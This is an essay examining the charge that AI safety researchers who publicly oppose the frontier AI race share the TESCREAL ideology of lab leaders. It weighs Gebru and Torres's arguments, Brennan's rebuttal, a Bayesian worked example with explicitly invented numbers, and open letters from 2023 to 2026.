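# AI safety researchers' public opposition to the frontier AI race, and whether it sets them apart from lab leaders

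## The AI race, the people in it and the word TESCREAL

The frontier AI race is the competition among a few companies to build the most capable general AI systems first. Since 2023, many researchers who study how such systems might cause a catastrophe have publicly opposed the race through open letters, resignations and calls for a shutdown. Some critics of the industry still place these researchers in the same ideological family as the executives they oppose. The best-known version of that charge comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who named the family TESCREAL, an acronym formed from the names of seven movements.

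### The race at the end of 2026

The present phase of the AI race began in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. In *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, Parekh (2026) describes the race as a contest between OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He puts Anthropic's yearly revenue rate at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion, and values each company at more than a trillion dollars.

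Google is hard to leave out on model quality alone. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic took first place from Google only in mid-November on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely cited score of model ability. A Chinese survey from August 2026, TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运*, counts Elon Musk's xAI, which had by then merged with his rocket company SpaceX, as the fourth American giant. Meta competes too, and an Arabic comparison from November 2026, El Badil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل*, puts the Chinese company DeepSeek beside the Americans, mainly because its prices are low and anyone can download its models.

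Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 12 models between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 over the year to that point, according to a tally in the Hindi daily Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). In August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, had compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, with the drivers slowing down behind a safety car, though he noted that no formal agreement bound anyone to slow. The autumn releases suggest that the slowdown didn't last long. A count of releases is only a rough guide, since it doesn't show how hard each company is pushing on unreleased models.

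It is less clear what the companies are racing towards. Siegler suggests several goals, including better models, talent and artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that a race to AGI was under way at all, though it grants that the rhetoric had moved in that direction. Much of the rhetoric is about China. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, have both argued that democracies should develop AGI before authoritarian states do, and in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The doubt seems fair for a race between states towards an agreed goal, but it applies much less to the commercial competition between companies, which is the race that safety researchers mostly oppose.

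### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* (2026) defines it as AI that matches human ability across virtually all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet the charter's definition but not Wikipedia's, because many cognitive tasks earn no money.

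The term "artificial general intelligence" is newer than the goal it describes. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American, for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that it caught on among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and wanted to return to broadly capable machines. According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the term in 2007 at the suggestion of Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Goertzel and Legg also come up in the argument over TESCREAL.

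The next step is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Many people expect AI to reach it through recursive self-improvement, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, define as the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor on its own. Some of the people they follow think this could happen by the summer of 2027. Anthropic has already presented a milder form of the process to investors as an advantage. Its filing for a stock-market listing described a cycle in which each version of Claude helps build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. If that works, a small lead could grow into a large one, which helps explain why companies that say they fear the technology still want to build it first.

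Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that people want it to pursue. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, the first difficulty is writing down complex human objectives precisely enough for a machine. Someone also has to decide whose objectives count, and whether to go by what people say they want, what they choose, or what is good for them. AI ethics researchers use the same word for different worries, such as a model that reproduces social prejudice. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces part of the friction between AI safety and AI ethics to this double use. From here on, alignment has the safety researchers' sense of keeping very capable systems from acting against human interests.

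### Five groups that people confuse

Public debate tends to sort everyone into those who fear AI and those who don't. At least five groups are involved.

Lab leaders are the chief executives, founders and chief scientists of the companies in the race, such as Altman, Amodei, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They expect AGI soon, and Altman has said OpenAI is confident it knows how to build it. Several also say it could be lethal. In 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a one-sentence warning about human extinction, as Mobile World Live's *Tech leaders warn of AI extinction threat* reported. So a publicly stated fear of catastrophe doesn't distinguish lab leaders from critics.

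Safety researchers work inside the same companies, where they test the models for dangerous abilities, look for ways to control them and try to align them. They depend on the race for their salaries and have much less say over it than their employers. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan 2026). Senior executives also signed, so the number isn't a count of dissenting safety staff. The gap between staff and leaders is clearer at Anthropic. Jasmine Sun wrote in the *New York Times* in November that some employees there asked whether the company should stop training better frontier models even if its rivals carried on. Amodei rejected the idea and urged staff to stop listening to outside activists.

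Those activists include a third group, the safety researchers and organisations outside the companies, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI US. Their demands vary. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, led by the physicist Max Tegmark, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and strong public support for building it. Other groups concentrate on testing models or drafting rules for them.

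AI ethics researchers start from harms that AI is doing now, such as biased decisions about jobs, policing and benefits, the use of artists' work without consent, and low pay for the workers who clean up training data. Gebru is a leading figure among them. Her institute, DAIR, studies the industry's dependence on precarious workers, many of them in the Global South. It also studies the ideas of the people trying to build AGI, according to a TIME profile of Gebru. Many AI ethics researchers think talk of extinction is a distraction that suits the companies.

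*Mind the Gap!*, a study of 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, finds that over 80% of collaborations stay within either AI ethics or AI safety. The study leaves out blog posts and institute reports, where a lot of safety work appears. The two fields are closer in subject matter than that figure suggests. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), an analysis of 3,555 papers, finds that ethics researchers deal mostly with injustice and tangible damage and safety researchers with risks from future capabilities, but that both worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

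Accelerationists want AI development to go faster. They think AI will cure diseases and end scarcity, and that every delay therefore causes deaths. The investor Marc Andreessen made this case in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", where he also attacked tech ethics, trust-and-safety work and the fear of extinction. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the hardware company Extropic and posts online as Beff Jezos, is another prominent accelerationist. Accelerationists and the outside safety organisations hold nearly opposite views on the speed of development.

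These labels are confusing partly because "lab leader" is a job and "accelerationist" is an opinion, so a lab leader may be an accelerationist or may argue the opposite. Amodei, for example, is hard to classify. He left OpenAI after disagreements over its direction and its approach to safety, co-founded Anthropic in 2021 as the careful alternative, and now runs one of the two leading companies in the race. Hostile commentators sometimes group him with his critics. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* calls both Anthropic and the groups that want to shut it down "doomers", the usual nickname for people who think AI is likely to kill everyone.

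Yoshua Bengio fits badly for other reasons. He shared a Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for helping to invent the methods that today's models use, and he now warns about where they lead. Gebru, who had known him for years, said in a conversation that Truthdig published as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that he had been outside the TESCREAL milieu and then quite suddenly adopted its fears. By March 2026 he had signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which opposes a "race to replace" people with machines. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, also signed it.

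The most loosely connected group so far came together on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Verdon, Torres, MIRI's president Nate Soares and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin all signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a short text that accuses the company of racing to build the thing it warns about. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, attributed the breadth of the list partly to wording vague enough for almost anyone to accept, which is probably right. A shared dislike of one company is little evidence of what its critics want instead. Three years earlier, Bristow and colleagues had made the broader point that people who work on AI risk disagree on many separate questions, including how soon AI will do most paid work and how much control anyone has over the course of technology, so two camps can't cover all the combinations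 of views.

### What TESCREAL stands for

Gebru and Torres coined the acronym while writing a paper about the ideas behind the push for AGI. Torres, who had been a longtermist for years before turning against the movement, explained at the Truthdig event that the same few names kept appearing in several movements. Their standard example was Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* made the danger famous. He was a transhumanist, had taken part in the extropian movement, expected a singularity, was close to the rationalists and effective altruists, and had helped to found longtermism. Listing all this for every person made the text unmanageable, so they combined the movements into one word. DAIR's *TESCREAL* dates the coinage to 2023; the paper appeared in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024.

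The seven parts, in order:

- Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to enhance the human body and mind radically, perhaps until they become a new kind of being.
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement. It grew up around the philosopher Max More and his Extropy Institute in the early 1990s, and it looked forward to indefinitely long lives.
- Singularitarianism puts its hopes or fears in the singularity, which usually means the moment when an AI starts to improve itself and quickly leaves humans far behind.
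- Cosmism, in the modern form that Goertzel promotes, wants humanity or its successors to settle space and eventually re-engineer the universe. The name goes back to Russian thinkers of the nineteenth century.
- Rationalism here means an online community, centred on blogs such as LessWrong, whose members try to reason better and correct their own biases. It has little to do with the rationalism of Descartes.
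- Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find out how a person can do the most good with a given amount of money or time.
- Longtermism holds that improving the far future is a key moral priority, since most of the people who will ever live may live then.

Most short definitions of the bundle come from its critics, and members of these movements would often choose kinder words. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, calls the sequence of movements in the acronym a compact intellectual history in chronological order. Following Torres, he treats the first four as varieties of transhumanism, and he presents rationalism as a strong influence on the last two. He also notes that Andreessen has embraced the label "TESCREAList", which few others it describes have done.

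The connection with AGI is mainly through longtermism, and Torres explains it with arithmetic. Longtermists use one estimate of 10^58 possible future people, a number so large that the 1.3 billion people now living in multidimensional poverty hardly count in comparison. Someone who accepts this arithmetic and thinks AGI will determine whether those future people ever exist has a reason to care about AGI more than almost anything else. That could lead them to build AGI or to try to stop others from building it.

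Gebru and Torres claim that these ideologies drive the AGI race. In her summary of *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) quotes their concession that not everyone with the goal of building AGI subscribes to such worldviews. But they include opponents of the race in the bundle as well as participants. At the Truthdig event, Torres named Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, as the best example of a doomer within the TESCREAL movement. Gebru described Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute, who had recently asked for a pause in their 2023 letter, as part of the same crowd that had founded OpenAI.

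Gebru and Torres argue that one ideology drives the AI race, yet many of the people they count among its holders publicly oppose the race. Torres's explanation is that doomers and accelerationists hope for the same future and disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first.

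## What the claim of a shared ideology says and what would count against it

If Torres is right that doomers and accelerationists share a hope and disagree about the odds, then a safety researcher can oppose the race and still belong to the bundle, so opposition alone would prove very little. Gebru and Torres make several claims about the people who warn, and these need different kinds of evidence, so how much opposition proves depends on the claim.

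### What Gebru and Torres say about the people who warn

At the Truthdig event in 2023, Torres called the two camps schools of thought within one movement. Both hope for a future in which people become digital, live forever and spread through space.

Gebru made a similar argument from history. She called utopia and apocalypse "two sides of the same coin" and said the same circle of people keeps swinging between promise and alarm. In her account, Musk and the investor Peter Thiel put money into DeepMind, and the circle panicked when Google bought it and founded OpenAI in response. Some people then left OpenAI to found Anthropic because they thought it wasn't committed enough to effective altruism. She saw the 2023 pause letter as the next turn of the cycle, since Musk signed it and then announced his own AI company.

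These two accounts differ more than the speakers acknowledge. Torres describes a sincere disagreement between people with one vision, and Ethan Zuckerman also treats both camps as sincere in Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*. Gebru's account is more about motive, at least for Musk, who she thinks raises the alarm whenever someone else controls the leading company. Her account is easier to test, because if alarm is mostly about control, the people who raise it should go on to start or back a company of their own. Musk did, but his case is weak evidence about researchers who have never tried to run a lab.

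Torres gave the fuller written version in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. In Torres's account, transhumanists saw superintelligent AGI as the most direct route to utopia, but some began to fear it would backfire as it came closer. Torres puts Yudkowsky at the doomer end, Andreessen at the accelerationist end, and the Future of Life Institute among the moderates, because it had asked only for a six-month pause. The best evidence in the article is Yudkowsky's reply when asked how many deaths would be acceptable to prevent AGI. He said that enough people should survive to form a viable population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". So at least one leading opponent of AGI has defended extreme measures by appeal to a future in space.

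After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then took him back in November 2023, Torres published *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* in Truthdig. Torres describes a map five feet wide on which effective altruism and accelerationism are about an inch apart and AI ethics is some three feet away, and calls the quarrel between the first two a family dispute. The article also lists real differences. Verdon puts the risk of an AGI catastrophe at zero or nearly zero, opposes regulation and wants civilisation to use as much energy as possible. Longtermists want governments to step in, and they want to maximise value, which may mean the total of pleasant experience. Torres places Altman somewhere between the two because he had asked for regulation.

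Torres's map places people mainly by how they imagine the far future. If it placed them by what they think governments should do about AGI now, Yudkowsky and Verdon would be at opposite edges.

Torres's reasons for leaving longtermism help explain why Torres cares more about the future people imagine than about the policy they support. At the event, Torres gave three: reading scholars who weren't white men, finding the arguments in population ethics weaker than expected, and reading the history of utopian movements that turned violent. Torres said those movements combined a vision of paradise with a willingness to let the ends justify the means. On this view, someone who holds both could be dangerous whether they want to build AGI or stop it.

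For Gebru, the main subject was eugenics. She and Torres trace transhumanism to twentieth-century eugenicists such as Julian Huxley, president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The older eugenics tried to control who had children. The newer kind, as they describe it, would alter people directly through genetic engineering and other technology, and they say the old contempt for the supposedly unintelligent runs throughout the present movements. The relevant evidence on that charge would be what a safety researcher says about intelligence, race and disability, and the researcher's statements about the AI race have no bearing on it.

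### Bengio, Hinton and the limits of the charge

Gebru conceded that Bengio came from outside the bundle, and at the same event she said the same of Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern deep learning, who left Google in 2023 and began warning about AI. Torres recalled that longtermists had once struggled to convince either man that superintelligence was worth worrying about. Gebru's explanation was that deep-learning researchers had worked for decades without these ideas, then merged with people from the bundle at companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI. Bengio talked to Tegmark, and Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI. Gebru called the whole thing a secular religion partly because Bengio's views changed so suddenly.

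If two people with no background in transhumanism or longtermism can come to fear extinction, then the fear isn't a reliable sign of the ideology. A person can object to the death of everyone now alive without having any view about the distant future. Gebru might answer that the two have since adopted the ideology. To show that, she would need evidence that they accepted the rest of it, including its ideas about digital descendants and settling galaxies, but she described only a change of mind about danger.

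Gebru and Torres were more careful in the *First Monday* paper than they had been when speaking. They concede that some people who pursue AGI don't share these worldviews and, according to Jaiswal, that people working on AGI may not see how close they are to the movement. According to the notes to Globaia's field guide, people associated with the ideologies don't all believe every part of them. Read this way, the paper makes a claim about what drives the race without implying that any particular safety researcher is a transhumanist.

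They are blunter about organisations. Jaiswal quotes their charge that presenting AGI as a safety issue lets companies call themselves "AI safety" organisations while they make unsafe products, gather power and evade accountability. The passage is about companies trying to build AGI, so it fits Anthropic much better than MIRI, which builds no such products and wants Anthropic to stop.

The paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society republished, goes further, describing researchers who work towards "safe AGI" without seriously questioning whether anyone can or should build it. That may have been fair to much of the work inside the companies, but it was already wrong about Yudkowsky, whose call for a ban Torres had reported months earlier. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a prohibition also makes it a poor description of the field's most visible organisations.

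Gebru and Torres reach the same practical conclusion as Yudkowsky on one point, that the companies can't safely do what they say they are doing, but for different reasons. In their abstract, Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can test AGI for safety, because a system with no defined use gives engineers nothing definite to test against. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to build a superhuman system that won't kill everyone.

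The word "TESCREAList" is also a problem, because Torres defines it in two ways in the same Truthdig article. Early on it means someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later it means anyone linked to more than one of the ideologies. A safety researcher who rejects transhumanism and space settlement doesn't meet the first definition. Someone with a few years in effective altruism and a LessWrong account might meet the second, which would probably also have covered Torres in the past. Later writers don't always keep the paper's qualifications. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of anti-Blackness and AI safety, cites Gebru and Torres for the view that the bundle underlies the AI safety movement as a whole.

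### Four claims that run together

At least four claims are mixed up in these texts.

- The common-goal claim is that safety researchers and lab leaders both want AGI built, and built soon.
- The common-premises claim is that both groups share one picture of the future and its value, and differ mainly on how likely catastrophe is.
- The common-origin claim is that both groups came out of the same movements, institutions and funders.
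- The common-effect claim is that safety researchers' warnings and work help the race along, whatever they intend.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. For example, former colleagues can want opposite things, and people can help a cause they oppose.

### Wanting AGI, and wanting it soon

Torres states the common goal most plainly in *TESCREAL*, a reference entry written after the 2024 paper. According to its summary, the movement's philosophy implies that "humanity must build AGI as quickly as possible", provided that its builders can control it. What this means in practice depends on when control becomes possible. If control is two years away, the philosophy supports a race, but if it is a century away, the philosophy supports a hundred-year ban, and someone who fully accepted it could sign every petition against the companies. Read loosely, then, the common goal is a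 shared hope for the distant future, which is the same as the common-premises claim. Public opposition can test only the strict version, in which safety researchers want AGI soon.

If the strict version of the claim were true, safety researchers would object to particular companies and methods, but seldom to building AGI itself. They would ask for short pauses, and their objections would fade once a company they trust took the lead. A call for a six-month pause fits this pattern, since someone who wants AGI built soon after the pause ends could sign it. Calls for a ban with no end date, or with conditions nobody could meet for decades, would count against the claim. So would opposition to the company most like the researchers, the one that talks about safety in their own vocabulary.

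An act is also stronger evidence of conviction when it requires a sacrifice that someone without the conviction would not make. Such an act is called a costly signal. Signing a letter takes a famous professor little time. Giving up a well-paid job or a say in important decisions is a larger sacrifice, and a person who secretly wanted AGI soon would have little reason to make it.

### Sharing a picture of the future

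Opposition is much weaker evidence against the common-premises claim. If two people expect the same glorious future but one thinks AGI will probably destroy it, that person ought to oppose AGI. Evidence against the claim therefore has to come from the reasons people give and from what would change their minds.

Torres's quotations from longtermists provide a good test of whether a researcher shares the ideology. Toby Ord, a co-founder of effective altruism, wrote that preserving humanity forever as it is now might squander most of its potential. Bostrom wrote that permanently ruling out a transformation of human nature might be an existential catastrophe. People who hold these views can support a long delay in building superintelligence, but they can't accept a permanent ban. So a safety researcher who would accept one, or who thinks replacing humans would be wrong even if the replacements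 flourished, doesn't share the ideology. A researcher who says the ban should end once alignment is solved may well share it.

Open letters seldom show which kind of person signed, because their organisers write them for wide agreement and leave out the beliefs in dispute. The reasons people give in public are also weak evidence, because campaigners choose arguments that work. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI, behind jobs and human relationships (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A longtermist who had read that research would have reason to talk about jobs instead. Surveys, long interviews and things written for colleagues are better evidence of what people believe.

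### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows roughly how differently one act changes the probability of each of these claims. The numbers here are invented only to illustrate the reasoning.

Take one safety researcher and start with even odds that she wants AGI soon. Suppose that a researcher who wants AGI soon would publicly oppose the race with probability 0.05, and one who doesn't would oppose it with probability 0.7. She then opposes it publicly. The probability that she wants AGI soon becomes

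0.5 × 0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.025 ÷ 0.375 ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 per cent.

The next calculation again starts at even odds, this time that she shares the lab leaders' picture of the future. Someone who shares it might well oppose the race out of fear, so the assumed probability of opposition is 0.6 for someone who shares it and still 0.7 for someone who doesn't. Her opposition then lowers the probability that she shares it only slightly, from 50 per cent to about 46 per cent (0.30 ÷ 0.65).

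| Claim about the researcher | Chance she opposes the race if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief after she does, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common goal | 0.05 | 0.7 | 7% |
| Common goal, where opposing is cheap | 0.4 | 0.7 | 36% |
| Common premises | 0.6 | 0.7 | 46% |
| Common effect | 0.7 | 0.7 | 50% |

How strongly an act of opposition counts against each claim depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. The ratio is 14 to 1 against a common goal but only 7 to 6 against common premises. Starting from even odds, five independent acts at 7 to 6 would still leave the common-premises claim at about 32 per cent. Real acts would lower it less because they aren't independent, since the same people sign one letter after another.

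A defender of Gebru would dispute the second row. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction while running companies in the race, so signing a warning can't be all that rare among people who want AGI. If alarm also brings attention and funding, 0.05 is far too low. Much of the disagreement about safety researchers' motives depends on that number, which should be higher for signing a one-sentence statement than for calling for the closure of the laboratory where one's friends work.

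The two probabilities in the last row are equal because the common-effect claim is about consequences. Whether a researcher's warnings have the hidden effect of helping the race does not change how likely the researcher is to issue them.

### Coming from the same place

Public opposition is almost no evidence for or against the claim that safety researchers and lab leaders have a common origin, since people can oppose an institution they came from, as Martin Luther opposed the Catholic Church. If anything, a shared origin should produce opposition in which critics and executives know one another and the critics are often former colleagues or funders. The relevant evidence is the record of careers, grants and founding meetings.

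Evidence that many opponents arrived by other routes could weaken the claim. By Gebru's account, Hinton and Bengio did. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, which sent people into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. But Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told the newspaper that his side now includes Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders. Presumably none of them came to their position through the Extropy Institute, but they aren't safety researchers either, so they show only that a person can oppose the AI companies without sharing the movement's history.

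AI ethics researchers also explain the focus on extinction without appealing to a movement. Bristow and colleagues report their argument that elites worry about extinction because it is the one AI harm likely to reach them, while biased algorithms mostly hurt other people. If that is right, wealthy researchers with no interest in transhumanism would worry about extinction too, and the bundle would explain less of that worry.

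Some critics go further and argue that these origins undermine the legitimacy of alignment research. That inference is weak, because a suspicious origin is a good reason to check an argument, but the argument could still be sound. The checking has been patchy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found plenty of criticism of existential-risk talk in the media but hardly any scholarly work that rigorously developed the opposing position.

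### Can a researcher refute the common-effect claim?

The common-effect claim comes in several versions, and some of the sharpest come from inside the safety community.

One version of the claim comes from the linguist Emily Bender (2024), who in *"AI safety" is AI hype* called AI safety more hype for the technology and a dangerous distraction for policymakers. She was responding to an open letter from the investment firm SV Angel, whose first signatories included OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Companies wrote and signed that letter, though, so it is poor evidence about researchers who want those companies to stop.

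Another version of the claim concerns the safety frameworks that AI developers publish, which set out when a company has to act. According to *Whose Safety?*, catastrophic-risk thinking has shaped these frameworks. The harms that fall on Black people aren't among the triggers for action, so a company can follow its framework fully and change nothing for them.

Insiders worry about the version of the claim that concerns labour. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* complained that the careers charity 80,000 Hours sends readers straight from its job board to jobs at AGI companies, although many of those readers know little about the problems of working there. A comment under *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* claimed that a significant part of the safety community makes excuses for the largest AI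 companies because it profits from them or hopes to work for them. These are forum comments, and neither commenter gives figures for how many people behave this way, but they show that the charge doesn't depend on hostility to the movement.

A determined critic can fit anything a safety researcher does into the claim of a shared ideology, so nothing she does will refute it. On this reading, if she takes a safety job at OpenAI, she makes its products easier to sell. If she warns the public from outside, she advertises how powerful the products are. If she resigns in protest or calls for a ban, she creates headlines about a technology so strong that it frightens its makers. If she says nothing, the race continues without her objection.

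This isn't quite a fault, since the claim isn't about her conduct. Evidence about the consequences of warnings could refute it, if the critic specifies a mechanism. If warnings are hype, investors and customers should value AI companies more after prominent warnings than they otherwise would. If warnings mainly recruit staff, a good share of the people they persuade should end up building more capable models. If warnings distract, legislators who hear more about extinction should do less about discrimination or working conditions. Warnings that led to binding limits or a long halt in training would count against all three mechanisms.

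Someone in the discussion of technical safety work asked the right question, whether it would be better if nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind worked on safety at all, but nobody can rerun history to answer it. The critic still has to claim that the net effect favours the race. Warnings almost certainly have some effect that suits the companies, but the same is true of the critics' own books and lectures about AI.

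### Brennan's reply

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a 2024 essay in the magazine Asterisk, Brennan accepts part of the common-premises claim. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about nearly everything practical, Brennan argues, but they start from shared assumptions: that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to decide it, and that humanity's descendants can and should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant listening to both parties would notice that they want elections, free criticism of rulers and one law for everyone, and an honest guide would explain that what they share is liberal democracy. In the same way, the word TESCREAL can help an outsider follow an argument in Silicon Valley.

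Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of the people in it. An effective altruist can accept the arguments for worrying about advanced AI and reject transhumanism. Brennan writes that many members of these movements talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means following an unusual line of argument only part of the way. Some worry about AI but deny that a larger, unhappier population could be better than a smaller, happier one. Others work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets. Whether safety researchers share an ideology depends on how common such people are, which Brennan doesn't say. If most safety researchers get off early, "TESCREAL" describes the ideas they debate more than what they believe.

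The comparison with Republicans and Democrats leaves more of Torres's claim intact than it seems to. Both parties mostly hold the ideology of liberal democracy, so a monarchist would be right to count them as one camp. Torres is in roughly the monarchist's position, outside the shared assumptions and opposed to them. But it doesn't follow that Republicans and Democrats want the same president, and a critic who infers a common goal from common premises makes the same kind of mistake.

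They also disagree about how much the philosophy matters. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that, more than a decade earlier, an acquaintance had explained to her that working on AI came first because even a minute chance of a superintelligence wiping out humanity outweighed everything else, given how many people might live in the future. Brennan answers that hardly anyone reasons this way. People who worry about AI generally expect it to arrive well before 2100, and anyone who thinks it might kill everyone within thirty years will worry about it with or without longtermism. On that view, the dispute between Torres and the longtermists is mainly about facts. Gebru and Brennan may both be describing real people. The argument from tiny probabilities was probably more common when superintelligence seemed remote, and it matters less to someone who expects superintelligence within the decade.

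Torres, too, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Brennan quotes Torres's earlier view that, at the present rate of technological development, a global catastrophe is almost certainly a matter of time, and Torres has called for slowing or halting innovation altogether. Brennan's essay accuses Torres of dodging the question of enforcement by supporting a moratorium while condemning Yudkowsky for backing a treaty that would permit military strikes. That accusation seems too quick, because a government can stop its own companies without military strikes, and force becomes an issue only for states that refuse. More important here, Torres expects catastrophe and wants AI research stopped, yet rejects the whole TESCREAL bundle. So neither fearing catastrophe nor demanding a ban shows that someone is a TESCREAList.

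Some members of these movements have replied by applying the same method to their critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces nearly all left-wing and academic opposition to effective altruism, AI safety and technological progress to a single hidden tradition. The post claims that this tradition moved from the political right to the left after the Second World War and 1968, and took its modern form in the environmental and anti-globalisation activism of the 1990s. Gebru could reasonably answer that she came to her views through her work on biased systems and her dismissal from Google, and that resembling anti-globalisation protesters doesn't show what she thinks. A safety researcher who learned about the alignment problem from a machine-learning paper could give Torres much the same answer.

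## Open letters and petitions, 2023 to 2026

Signing a petition takes little effort, but petitions allow a direct comparison because safety researchers and lab leaders have had to decide whether to sign the same short texts. Four statements matter most. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) demanded a halt to the largest training runs. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about the risk of extinction from AI. The Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025. In July 2026, employees of the AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development.

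| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement | Pacing the Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Dated 22 March 2023, public on 28 March | 30 May 2023 | 22 October 2025 | 28 July 2026 |
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety | Future of Life Institute | Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI |
| Demand | All labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, or governments impose a moratorium | No specific action; reducing extinction risk should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Nobody develops superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support | The US government supports an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development |
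| Signatures | Over 1,100 at launch, 31,810 in the end | Over 350 at launch | Over 700 at launch, 134,015 by August 2026 | 1,134 at launch, 1,324 within days |
| Who signed | Academics, executives, members of the public | AI scientists, executives, public figures | Scientists, politicians, clergy, celebrities, members of the public | Employees of AI companies |
| Heads of leading labs | None (Musk signed, months before he announced xAI) | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei | None among the names announced | Amodei |
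| What followed | No general pause | No binding measure; later campaigners quoted the developers' own warning | The companies kept building | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it; state lawmakers backed pacing; new frontier models came out by November |

### The pause letter and the companies' answers

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter after consulting Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Under the proposed pause, companies would stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, but could go on improving and selling what they already had. The pause had to be public and verifiable and to cover all the important developers. During it, the companies and independent experts would write shared safety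 rules for outsiders to audit.

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter called for a pause of "at least 6 months", though people tend to remember only the six months. It also called for rules that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard few researchers at the time would have claimed to know how to meet. Signatories could therefore read the letter as a call for a very long halt or for a pause that would end that autumn. This made it suitable both for people who wanted AGI soon and for people who didn't want it at all.

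The companies mostly avoided answering, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic rejected a pause in principle or agreed to one. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100*, reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented on the letter. An Anthropic spokesperson said it was helpful that people were beginning to debate different approaches to safety, and pointed to an older company blog post. Altman later complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Meyer (2023) in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*.

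Andrew Ng, a deep-learning researcher who ran the company Landing AI, did reject the moratorium, calling it "a terrible idea". He argued that new AI applications were already helping people in education, health care and food, and that only governments could enforce a halt, though they didn't understand the technology. About two months after the letter, Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* noted that no moratorium had happened.

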